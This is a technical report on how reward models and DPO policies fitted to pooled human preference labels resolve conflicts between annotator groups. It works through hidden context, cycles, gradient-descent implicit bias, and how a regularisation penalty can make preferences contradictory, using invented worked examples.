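# How unregularised preference learning handles conflicting preferences from different groups of annotators

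## Preference data, hidden context and the penalties used in training

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of language models. People compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust a model until its scores or outputs match those comparisons as closely as the method allows. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers normally pool comparisons from many people, usually without recording who made which choice or why, and fit one model to the whole pool. When people disagree, no single ranking of the responses can match every choice. How the model resolves the conflict depends partly on the formula used to measure fit and partly on regularisation, which is any penalty or restraint that discourages some solutions and is absent from unregularised training.

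### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one an annotator preferred. OpenAI gave an early detailed account of collecting such pairs in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

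Labelling has since become more industrial. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) describes data vendors who work from long written instructions and deliver labels in weekly batches. Annotators often mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response because such data are easy to optimise, which removes the distinction between mild and strong preferences. AI systems also supply some of the labels, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown.

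A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single value. To connect scores with labels they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b on prompt x is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

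Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. A margin of 0 gives the observed label a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. A model satisfies a preference when the margin is positive.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For n pairs with margins m₁ to mₙ, the log-likelihood is

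log-likelihood = log σ(m₁) + log σ(m₂) + … + log σ(mₙ).

Every term is negative, and a perfect fit would bring the total to zero. A pair contributes −0.13 at a margin of 2, −0.69 at a margin of 0, and −2.13 at a margin of −2. The slope of each term is σ(−m), which is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect on training. A correctly ranked pair has less effect as its margin grows, but the effect never disappears because log σ(m) keeps rising towards zero.

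Only differences between scores matter here, because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They also point out that the formula assumes a single function r for all annotators and has no variable for the annotator.

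### Two routes to a trained policy

The aim is a policy, the model that produces the responses, which one can treat as a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt. The older route has two stages. Developers first fit the reward model, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from the policy. The reference model π_ref is the model from which preference training starts, usually one already trained on written demonstrations. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The strength β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward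 model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The same paper introduced the second route, direct preference optimisation or DPO, which skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known solution. The policy that maximises the expression above is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

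where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of any margin. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a log-likelihood in terms of the policy alone. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, each pair contributes

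log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO is thus the same kind of fit as before, with a different expression for the margin. This margin can be positive even when the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 50%, and training moves these to 10% and 30%. The margin is now positive because the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the policy is still three times as likely to produce the rejected response. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test, counting a preference as satisfied only if the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This test agrees with the sign of the DPO margin when the reference model makes both responses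 equally likely.

The solution formula also shows how much β matters when people disagree. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1, the policy produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting, warns for this reason that errors in combining people's views can look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy.

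### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's label but is not part of the model's input. Their example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students in the United States with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they prefer to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority benefit slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

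Nobody in this story has made a mistake. Each customer answered correctly for their own case, and income, the fact that would explain the answers, is absent from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the hidden context as a variable z and give each person a utility u(a, z) for response a. The training data then reflect only an average,

p(a, b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

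If 80% of customers are well off and all choose in their own interest, 80% of the labels go against the grant. The labels would be the same if customers were identical, and each mildly preferred the other content and chose it four times out of five. The average does not measure how much the grant is worth to the remaining 20%. In the idealised case, a single reward model learns from such averages to rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins its comparisons.

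A student's income would stop being hidden context if the student stated it in the prompt. Prompts can also reveal context without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's public dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the prompts in the two halves differed so much that a model could predict from the prompt which standard applied, so they had to relabel half of the data to hide the context properly.

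Differences between people are the most obvious source of hidden context. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a group as annotators who rank all the responses identically, so members of a group can still differ in how strongly they feel. Instructions are another source, as in the Anthropic dataset, and they can change within a project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user when it collected training labels, then asked annotators to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Unrecorded circumstances also matter, such as the day of the week, which Siththaranjan and colleagues mention. Lambert adds that preferences can shift as someone works through a long series of examples.

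Siththaranjan and colleagues also count annotator error as hidden context, because a lapse of attention affects the label but isn't recorded in the input. A common model of this error gives each annotator a choice sharpness κ, so that the probability of choosing a over b is σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). At κ = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as κ grows the labels follow the annotator's own utilities more closely. Liu and colleagues consider a single κ per annotator too coarse, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others.

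Together, these sources often produce disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement rates of 72.6% among OpenAI's training annotators and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Random choices would give 50%. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16. Neither figure separates carelessness from real differences of opinion. The standard method doesn't separate them either. According to Halpern and colleagues, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Many prominent systems also keep only the majority's label for each pair, so a pair that divided people 80 to 20 enters training as if it had been unanimous.

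### Penalties and the stage at which each acts

Developers have several ways to restrain a fit, and these act at different points.

| Form of regularisation | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on scores | Fitting the reward model | Subtracts (λ/2) × the sum of squared scores from the objective |
| Penalty on weights (weight decay) | Fitting the reward model or DPO policy | Pulls the network's weights towards zero |
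| Stopping after one pass | Fitting the reward model or DPO policy | Ends training before margins grow large |
| Label smoothing | Fitting the reward model or DPO policy | Allows a small probability ε that each label is wrong |
| Training only some weights | Either stage | Narrows the range of models that training can reach |
| KL penalty | Optimising the policy; built into the DPO margin | Makes distance from the reference model costly, at strength β |

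The penalty on scores appears mostly in theoretical work. Siththaranjan and colleagues add it because the plain log-likelihood sometimes has no maximum. If all the labels on a pair favour the same response, a larger margin always fits slightly better, so the scores grow without limit. Any λ above zero prevents this and gives exactly one best solution. Label smoothing has a similar effect on each pair separately. It replaces log σ(m) with (1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m), which peaks at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.9 when ε is 5%.

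Early stopping is the form of regularisation that developers use most. Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, in which the model memorises the training pairs and does worse on new ones. OpenAI found that even one pass could cause overfitting when the pairs from each ranking were shuffled into the general pool, because every response then came up several times. The team instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists several recent projects that got strong results from two or more passes.

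In practice, training combines these restraints. For their experiments on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models for one pass, with a weight decay of 0.0001, using LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. None of these choices appears in the log-likelihood formula. Lambert's statement that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss is therefore right about terms added to the formula, but training choices like these still restrain the scores.

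"Unregularised" can therefore mean either that the developer subtracts no penalty from the log-likelihood while fitting the preference data, or that the developer sets β to zero while optimising a policy against the fitted reward. In the second case, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. The typical two-stage system is unregularised only in the first sense. Its reward model's loss has no explicit penalty, but according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty on the policy.

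DPO is harder to classify because its loss is a plain log-likelihood with nothing subtracted, and the KL penalty appears only through the factor β and the reference model inside the margin. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) argue in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy during training. They think this is why DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

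In discussing conflicting groups, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues write that, without regularisation, policies satisfying both of two preferences should be likelier than policies satisfying just one. A heavy enough penalty can reverse this order, and they call the two preferences contradictory when it does. They mean the likelihood of the annotators' labels, so the claim concerns unregularised learning in the first sense, a fit with no penalty. The claim is about how many margins are positive, whereas the log-likelihood depends on how large each margin is.

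## Worked cases of likelihood without a penalty

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues expect an unpenalised fit to favour models that satisfy more preferences because a policy's likelihood is "related to the total number of preferences passed by it". They offer no proof, and their main theorem does not depend on this remark. A few hand-picked margins are enough to test it, because the log-likelihood depends only on the margins. The examples below are original calculations with invented margins and labels, not results from their paper.

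### Two preferences

If a model fails one of two preferences, that pair's margin is zero or less, so the pair contributes at most log σ(0) = −log 2, or about −0.693, to the log-likelihood. The other pair's contribution is also negative, so the total is always below −0.693. If a model satisfies both preferences with equal margins m, its total is 2 log σ(m), which reaches −0.693 at m = log(1 + √2), or about 0.881. A model whose margins both exceed 0.881 therefore has a higher likelihood than any model that fails either preference.

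With smaller margins the claim can fail.

| Margins on the two pairs | Preferences satisfied | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 | −1.289 |
| 5 and −0.1 | 1 | −0.751 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.627 |
| 50 and −1 | 1 | −1.313 |

The model in the top row ranks both pairs correctly, but gives each label a probability of only about 52%. The model below it is almost certain of the first label and slightly wrong about the second. Compared with the top row, its log-likelihood is 0.638 higher on the first pair and only 0.100 lower on the second, so it has the higher total likelihood even though it ranks only one pair correctly.

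The bottom two rows show the same two models with every score multiplied by ten, which reverses the result without changing any rankings. As the multiplier grows, the log-likelihood of the model that satisfies both preferences rises towards zero, while the other model's falls without limit because it becomes more and more confident in its one mistake. So the claim does not hold for every pair of models, but it does hold for the best model of each kind. When some available model satisfies every preference and the scores are unbounded, the log-likelihood of such models can get arbitrarily close to zero, whereas a model that fails even one preference cannot exceed −0.693.

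The same argument works for any number of pairs, but the common margin needed to guarantee the result rises with the number of pairs, from about 2.6 for ten to about 7.3 for 1,000. With 1,000 pairs, a single failed preference affects the log-likelihood far less than the model's general level of confidence. A model with a margin of 3 on every pair has a log-likelihood of −48.6, while a model with margins of 8 on 999 pairs and zero on the last has a log-likelihood of −1.03.

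### A model too simple to satisfy everyone

Whether a model can satisfy all the labels depends on the model as well as on the labels. Consider a reward model with a single weight w, which scores each response as w times its length in hundreds of words. In 90 of 100 pairs, annotators choose a response that is 5 words longer than the alternative. In the other 10 pairs, they choose one that is 100 words shorter. Any positive w satisfies 90 labels and any negative w satisfies 10. The log-likelihood is

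90 log σ(0.05w) + 10 log σ(−w).

The log-likelihood peaks at w ≈ −1.2, where it is −67.8. It is −69.3 at w = 0 and lower at every positive weight, for example −73.3 at w = 1. The best fit therefore satisfies a tenth of the labels, although any positive weight would satisfy nine tenths.

This happens because each pair pulls on the weight in proportion to its difference in length. Near w = 0, the 90 pairs pull upwards with a total strength of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, and the other 10 pull downwards with a strength of 10 × 1 = 10. Even five pairs with a 100-word difference would outweigh 95 pairs with a 5-word difference.

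The example adapts a construction by Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012). In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, they studied how well a convex loss, such as the negative log-likelihood used here, substitutes for the number of errors. They proved that, however small the share of labels the best linear model gets wrong, the model with the lowest loss can get nearly every label wrong on some data. Their result also shows that if some linear model gets every label right, minimising the logistic loss produces no errors.

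A minority group of annotators can decide the outcome of an unpenalised fit if its members happen to compare responses that differ more on the features the model uses. Language models have billions of weights, so they can usually learn some feature that separates two sets of pairs. But two kinds of conflict remain however flexible the model is, as long as it gives each response one score.

### Opposite labels on one pair

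The simplest case is a split over the same two responses. Seven annotators prefer a, three prefer b, and m is the margin in favour of a. The log-likelihood is 7 log σ(m) + 3 log σ(−m), which peaks where σ(m) = 0.7, at m = log(7/3) ≈ 0.847. The fitted model ranks a first and predicts that an annotator will choose it 70% of the time, which matches the observed share.

Every positive margin agrees with the same seven labels, but the log-likelihood depends on the margin's size. It is −6.11 at the best margin, −6.93 at a tie and −9.49 at a margin of 3. A margin of −0.1 agrees with only the three dissenting labels, yet its log-likelihood of −7.14 is better than that of a margin of 3. Beyond the best margin, greater confidence in the majority's choice lowers the log-likelihood of the three dissenting labels by more than it raises that of the other seven.

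Dissent therefore limits the scores even without a penalty. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives the general rule, using sports teams as an example. If two teams have each beaten the other, either directly or through a chain of wins over other teams, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the wins run in only one direction, the stronger team's fitted probability of winning is 1 and the gap in strength is infinite.

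A moderate majority among annotators can still produce a one-sided policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a DPO policy fitted perfectly to a 70/30 split multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the majority's preferred response over the other by (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 4,800.

Disagreement between annotators can limit the scores only if both labels are in the training data. Chen and colleagues report that the vast majority of preference datasets in 2024 either had one rater per pair or published only the combined choice. Without the dissenting labels, nothing in the log-likelihood stops the gap between the two responses' scores from growing.

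### A cycle across three pairs

Conflict can also arise when no pair has opposite labels. Suppose the data contain one label for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. The three margins are r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a). These add up to zero, so no model can satisfy more than two of the labels.

Satisfying two of the three labels gives a lower likelihood than equal scores, which satisfy none. Margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 give a log-likelihood of −2.261, whereas equal scores give −2.079. No other scores do better than equal ones, because log σ is concave and the margins have a fixed sum, so the likelihood is highest when the margins are all equal. Scaling up the scores helped with two preferences, but here it increases the loss on the failed label by more than it reduces the loss on the other two.

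In a cycle, the number of labels a model satisfies does not determine its likelihood. Reversing the scores changes the margins to −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The model then satisfies one label instead of two, but its log-likelihood is unchanged at −2.261.

This can happen even when every individual is consistent. If three groups of equal size rank the responses a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. A developer who keeps only the majority's label for each pair gets these three labels, and the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward.

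The limitation comes from using a single score, so a larger network doesn't remove it. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck that has led researchers towards models of general preferences. Such a model predicts the outcome of each comparison without first scoring the two responses separately, so it can represent a cycle.

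### Opposed values on different pairs

Conflict is hardest to detect when annotators disagree about a general principle but never label the same pair. For example, an annotator who likes brief answers picks the shorter response to a prompt about a recipe, while another who likes thorough answers picks the longer response to a prompt about tax.

In the single-weight model of length, the two labels conflict directly. If the two length differences are equal, the labels pull the weight equally in opposite directions, and the best fit is a weight of zero, with a log-likelihood of −1.386. A flexible model can learn to prefer short answers about recipes and long answers about tax. Neither annotator holds this rule, and each would object to half of it. With a margin of 5 on each pair, the flexible model's log-likelihood is −0.013, and larger margins bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

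Here the claim holds, since the model that satisfies both preferences is the likelier one. However, the good fit is not evidence that the annotators agree or disagree, because two annotators with identical tastes, who both wanted more detail about tax than about recipes, could have produced the same labels and the same fitted scores. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's data, which Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, are a real case of two standards applied to separate sets of pairs. A penalty on such prompt-by-prompt rules can make the conflict detectable again, and the definition of contradictory preferences relies on this.

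On pairs like these, the margins can grow without limit. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this for DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. Every optimal policy then has infinite margins, whatever the KL strength β, although β can slow the approach to this solution. They argue that ordinary training comes close to these conditions, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the policy has far more parameters than there are pairs.

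Their result also shows that a high likelihood can be a poor guide to what a policy will produce. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 1%, and training reduces the preferred one to 0.01% and the rejected one to 0.0001%. With β = 1, the margin is 4.6, and the model predicts the annotator's choice with 99% probability. Yet the policy is now a hundred times less likely to give the preferred response, and most of its probability is on responses that nobody labelled. Fisch and colleagues found that the set of optimal policies includes some that give almost no probability to any preferred response in the data.

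Real datasets contain a mixture of these conflicts. Butler and Whelan describe that when some results run in one direction and others go both ways, the one-way results get fitted probabilities of 1, while the contested ones keep intermediate values. If seven of ten annotators prefer a to b, and everyone agrees about a pair of unrelated responses, the margin on the contested pair settles at 0.847, while the margin on the unanimous pair grows for as long as training continues. A large margin may therefore mean only that one person labelled the pair and no one else's label contradicted theirs.

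### Which solution gradient descent favours

When many models satisfy every label, all of them approach a log-likelihood of zero as their scores grow, so the training procedure determines which one is learned. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for a linear model these steps lead to one particular solution, even without a penalty.

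Their theorem covers separable data, meaning data on which some linear model gets every label right. For preference pairs, let xᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, so that the margin is w · xᵢ. The weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The weights grow without limit and all the margins go to infinity, but the direction of the weights settles down. Among all directions, it is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length, known as the maximum-margin solution. The reason lies in the slope σ(−m), which shrinks roughly as e^(−m) once m is large. Late in training, only the pairs with the smallest margins still have a noticeable effect, so the weights move to suit them.

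This has an odd consequence for minorities. Suppose 99 identical pairs depend on one weight and a single pair depends on another. Both weights start at zero and continuously follow the gradient of the log-likelihood.

| Training time | Margin on each of the 99 pairs | Margin on the single pair | Ratio of the smaller to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 9.20 | 4.57 | 0.50 |
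| 10,000 | 13.81 | 9.21 | 0.67 |

The model agrees with the labels on both kinds of pair from the start, but early on it is 99% sure of the common label and only 61% sure of the rare one. The gap between the margins then stays near log 99, or 4.6, while both margins grow, so their ratio slowly approaches 1. In the limit, the number of labels on each side does not affect the direction of the weights. Getting close to that limit takes a long time, because the direction usually converges only at the rate of 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, as Soudry and colleagues showed. If a developer stops training early, the common pairs will still have much larger margins.

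It is less clear how far the theorem applies to language models. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended it to networks made of several linear layers. They found that it holds for a large family of losses that shrink faster than any power of the margin, including the logistic loss, but not for losses that shrink more slowly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about machine-learning research practice, Lyu and Li proved a similar result in 2020 for a class of non-linear deep networks. In small image classifiers, they also saw margins keep growing after training had removed every error. Soudry and colleagues warn that the choice of optimiser matters, and that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, has a different bias.

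The most direct evidence on preference training comes from Sasaki and Sato (2026). In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, they applied the theorem to DPO by treating the policy as approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. The theory predicts that a few difficult pairs come to determine the update. To check this, they summed the slope σ(−m) for each of 1,000 pairs over training and measured the top tenth's share of the total. After one pass the share was about 11%, barely above the 10% that equal influence would give. After three passes it was 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The much smaller GPT-2 models needed 1,000 passes to reach 40% to 44%.

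Sasaki and Sato caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. They also did not look at who had labelled the difficult pairs. If those included pairs labelled by a minority group, further passes over the data would increase that group's influence on the weights. This effect would hardly have begun in the usual single pass.

### From exact cases to trained networks

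The pair of margins 5 and −0.1 is a counterexample to the claim that a higher count always means a higher likelihood, but it doesn't show how often training produces such margins. In the exact cases we can choose each margin freely, whereas in a network one update changes the margins of many pairs at once, and training ends long before the optimum.

Measurements on DPO suggest that the likelihood often rises with little change in the rankings. Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on Anthropic's data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They used the stricter test, counting a pair as correct only if the model gave the preferred response a higher probability. The loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement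 in the loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Part of the explanation is that the DPO margin measures change from the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of 50, then with β = 1 the pair's log-likelihood has to rise from −0.693 to about −0.020 before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies can get stuck before reaching that point, because the slope of the log-likelihood shrinks as the margin grows. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues train policies with a method that compares the policy's own probabilities, so this mismatch between margin and ranking doesn't arise.

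Models can fall far short of the theoretical optimum. For four publicly available models, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the pairs in a test set a perfectly optimised policy would rank correctly. The median estimate across values of β was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. The actual models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after correcting for response length.

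All of these figures cover only labelled pairs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which a change to the model can improve its ranking of the labelled responses while making it more likely to produce bad responses that are not in the data. The likelihood then rises even though people like the model's answers less.

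## Worked cases in which a penalty reverses the ranking

Without a penalty, nothing counts against the rule that satisfied both annotators by favouring short answers about recipes and long ones about tax. A penalty on the weights or scores does count against it, and if the penalty is strong enough, the best model satisfies only one of the two preferences and has a lower likelihood.

### What the definition compares

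Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues formalise this idea in their Definition 5. Two preferences are contradictory under a given regularisation scheme if any policy that satisfies both has a lower likelihood than a policy that satisfies "either".

The definition makes sense if "likelihood" means the penalised objective, which is the log-likelihood minus the penalty. The word can't have its usual meaning, because the likelihood of the labels depends only on the margins, and a penalty doesn't change the margins of a given policy. With that meaning, the definition would give the same answer under every regularisation scheme. The penalised reading also fits the explanation that follows the definition, in which a model satisfying both preferences would incur a "much greater regularization loss". In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues likewise describe a likelihood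 test that includes "a specific regularization mechanism".

The method they build on, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), offers a precedent. It fits a policy directly to comparisons between stretches of behaviour, using the policy's own log-probabilities as scores. With limited data, many policies tie for the best fit, and some give high probability to actions that never occur in the data. To break the ties, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected stretch's score by a factor below 1 inside the likelihood formula. There is also a Bayesian reason to call a penalised objective a likelihood. If one believes in advance that large weights are improbable, the penalised objective is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a model's probability given the labels.

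In the definition, "either" has to mean exactly one of the two preferences, and "a policy" has to mean at least one policy. If every policy that satisfies only one preference had to beat every policy that satisfies both, the definition would almost never apply, because some policies that satisfy only one have very large weights and score very badly. When the penalised objective has a single best model, the preferences are contradictory if that model satisfies only one of them and not contradictory if it satisfies both.

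No model can satisfy two opposite labels on the same pair, even with no penalty. The penalty matters when the labels concern different pairs.

### Three labels for politeness and one for bluntness

Suppose prompt 1 asks for a reply to a customer's complaint, and three annotators prefer a polite response to a blunt one. Prompt 2 asks for comments on a draft report, and one annotator prefers a blunt response to a polite one. These labels are invented, and the calculation is original to this report.

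The reward model is a weighted sum of two features. The first measures politeness. The second is zero except in the blunt response to prompt 2, where it equals ε. Subtracting the rejected response's features from the preferred response's gives (1, 0) for each politeness label and (−1, ε) for the bluntness label. With weights w₁ and w₂, the margins are w₁ on the first pair and εw₂ − w₁ on the second. A larger ε makes the prompts easier for the model to tell apart. At ε = 0.1, the second feature needs ten times as much weight as politeness to change the score by the same amount.

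The penalised objective is

3 log σ(w₁) + log σ(εw₂ − w₁) − (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Two hand-picked models show how a penalty can reverse the ranking when ε = 0.1. The first has weights of 1 and 20, which give both pairs a margin of 1, so it satisfies both preferences. The second has weights of 1 and 0, which give margins of 1 and −1, so it satisfies only the first preference. Their log-likelihoods are −1.253 and −2.253, so the first model ranks higher by exactly 1 without a penalty. But its penalty is larger by 200λ, so the second model ranks higher when λ exceeds 0.005.

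Those are only two of infinitely many models, and the definition depends on the best one. For any λ above zero, the objective has a single peak, where its slope in each weight is zero:

3σ(−w₁) − σ(w₁ − εw₂) − λw₁ = 0

εσ(w₁ − εw₂) − λw₂ = 0.

In the first equation, the three politeness labels pull w₁ up, the bluntness label pulls it down, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. In the second, the bluntness label pulls w₂ up against the penalty. The model stops satisfying the bluntness preference at the value of λ where the second margin is zero. Finding this value takes five steps.

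1. A zero margin means that σ(w₁ − εw₂) = 1/2, so the second equation gives w₂ = ε/(2λ).
2. A zero margin also means that w₁ = εw₂, so w₁ = ε²/(2λ).
3. Putting both facts into the first equation gives 3σ(−w₁) − 1/2 = ε²/2, so σ(−w₁) = (1 + ε²)/6.
4. Inverting the logistic function gives w₁ = ln((5 − ε²)/(1 + ε²)).
5. Steps 2 and 4 are two expressions for w₁. Setting them equal gives the threshold:

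λ* = ε² / (2 ln((5 − ε²)/(1 + ε²))).

The threshold is 0.72 for ε = 1 and 0.0031 for ε = 0.1.

The second margin is zero only at this λ, and the peak moves smoothly as λ changes, so the margin can change sign only once. When λ is close to zero, both margins are positive, as in any unpenalised fit that can satisfy every label. When λ is very large, the weights shrink to about 1/λ and ε/(2λ), and the second margin is negative if ε is below √2. The bluntness preference is therefore satisfied below λ* and unsatisfied from λ* upwards. The politeness preference is satisfied at every λ, because at w₁ = 0 the three politeness labels pull w₁ upwards with a strength of 1.5, and the bluntness label can pull it downwards with a strength of at most 1.

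| λ, with ε = 0.1 | Weight w₂ | Politeness margin | Bluntness margin | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30.2 | 2.18 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 0.0031 (λ*) | 16.0 | 1.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 1.26 | −0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.99 | −0.92 | 1 |

With λ = 0.001, the best model puts a weight of 30 on a feature that matters for only one label. Its log-likelihood is −0.68, but at λ = 0.01 its penalty would be 4.58 and its total −5.26. The best model at λ = 0.01 fits the labels much worse, with a log-likelihood of −1.79, but its total is higher, at −2.01. At λ = 0.1, the best model hardly uses the second feature and treats the four labels almost as if they were all about one pair, on which people had split three to one.

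### What moves the threshold

The same steps work for any number n of politeness labels against one bluntness label. The 5 in the formula becomes 2n − 1, and the threshold exists only if n is greater than 1 + ε².

| Politeness labels | λ* for ε = 1 | λ* for ε = 0.5 | λ* for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | 0.16 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.094 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.0017 |
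| 100 | 0.11 | 0.025 | 0.0009 |

The features affect the threshold far more than the size of the majority does. With three politeness labels, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold by a factor of 230. With ε = 0.1, increasing the majority from three labels to 100 lowers it by a factor of only about three, because the threshold depends on the number of labels only through a logarithm.

The threshold also depends on the total amount of data. With 300 politeness labels and 100 bluntness labels, the log-likelihood is 100 times as large, so the threshold at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.0031 to 0.31. A penalty of 0.01 would make the preferences contradictory in the small dataset but not in the large one, even though people disagree in the same proportion in both. This difference disappears if the developer averages the log-likelihood over the labels instead of summing it.

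Whether preferences count as contradictory therefore depends on the penalty, the features and the label counts, not on the annotators alone. A developer could remove the contradiction without changing anyone's opinion by switching to a base model whose features separate complaints from draft reports more sharply.

Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that the effect of label counts depends on the penalty. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and reduced one class's contribution to the loss by factors of up to 256. This changes the loss in the same way as changing the label counts. Without a penalty, the weighting changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. A penalty on the networks' weights restored part of the effect.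 Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large weights, restored none. Byrd and Lipton found it perplexing that the effect of the weighting depended on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty. The politeness example shows why this happens. Once the model can satisfy every label, the counts affect which labels it satisfies only if a penalty discourages it from satisfying them all.

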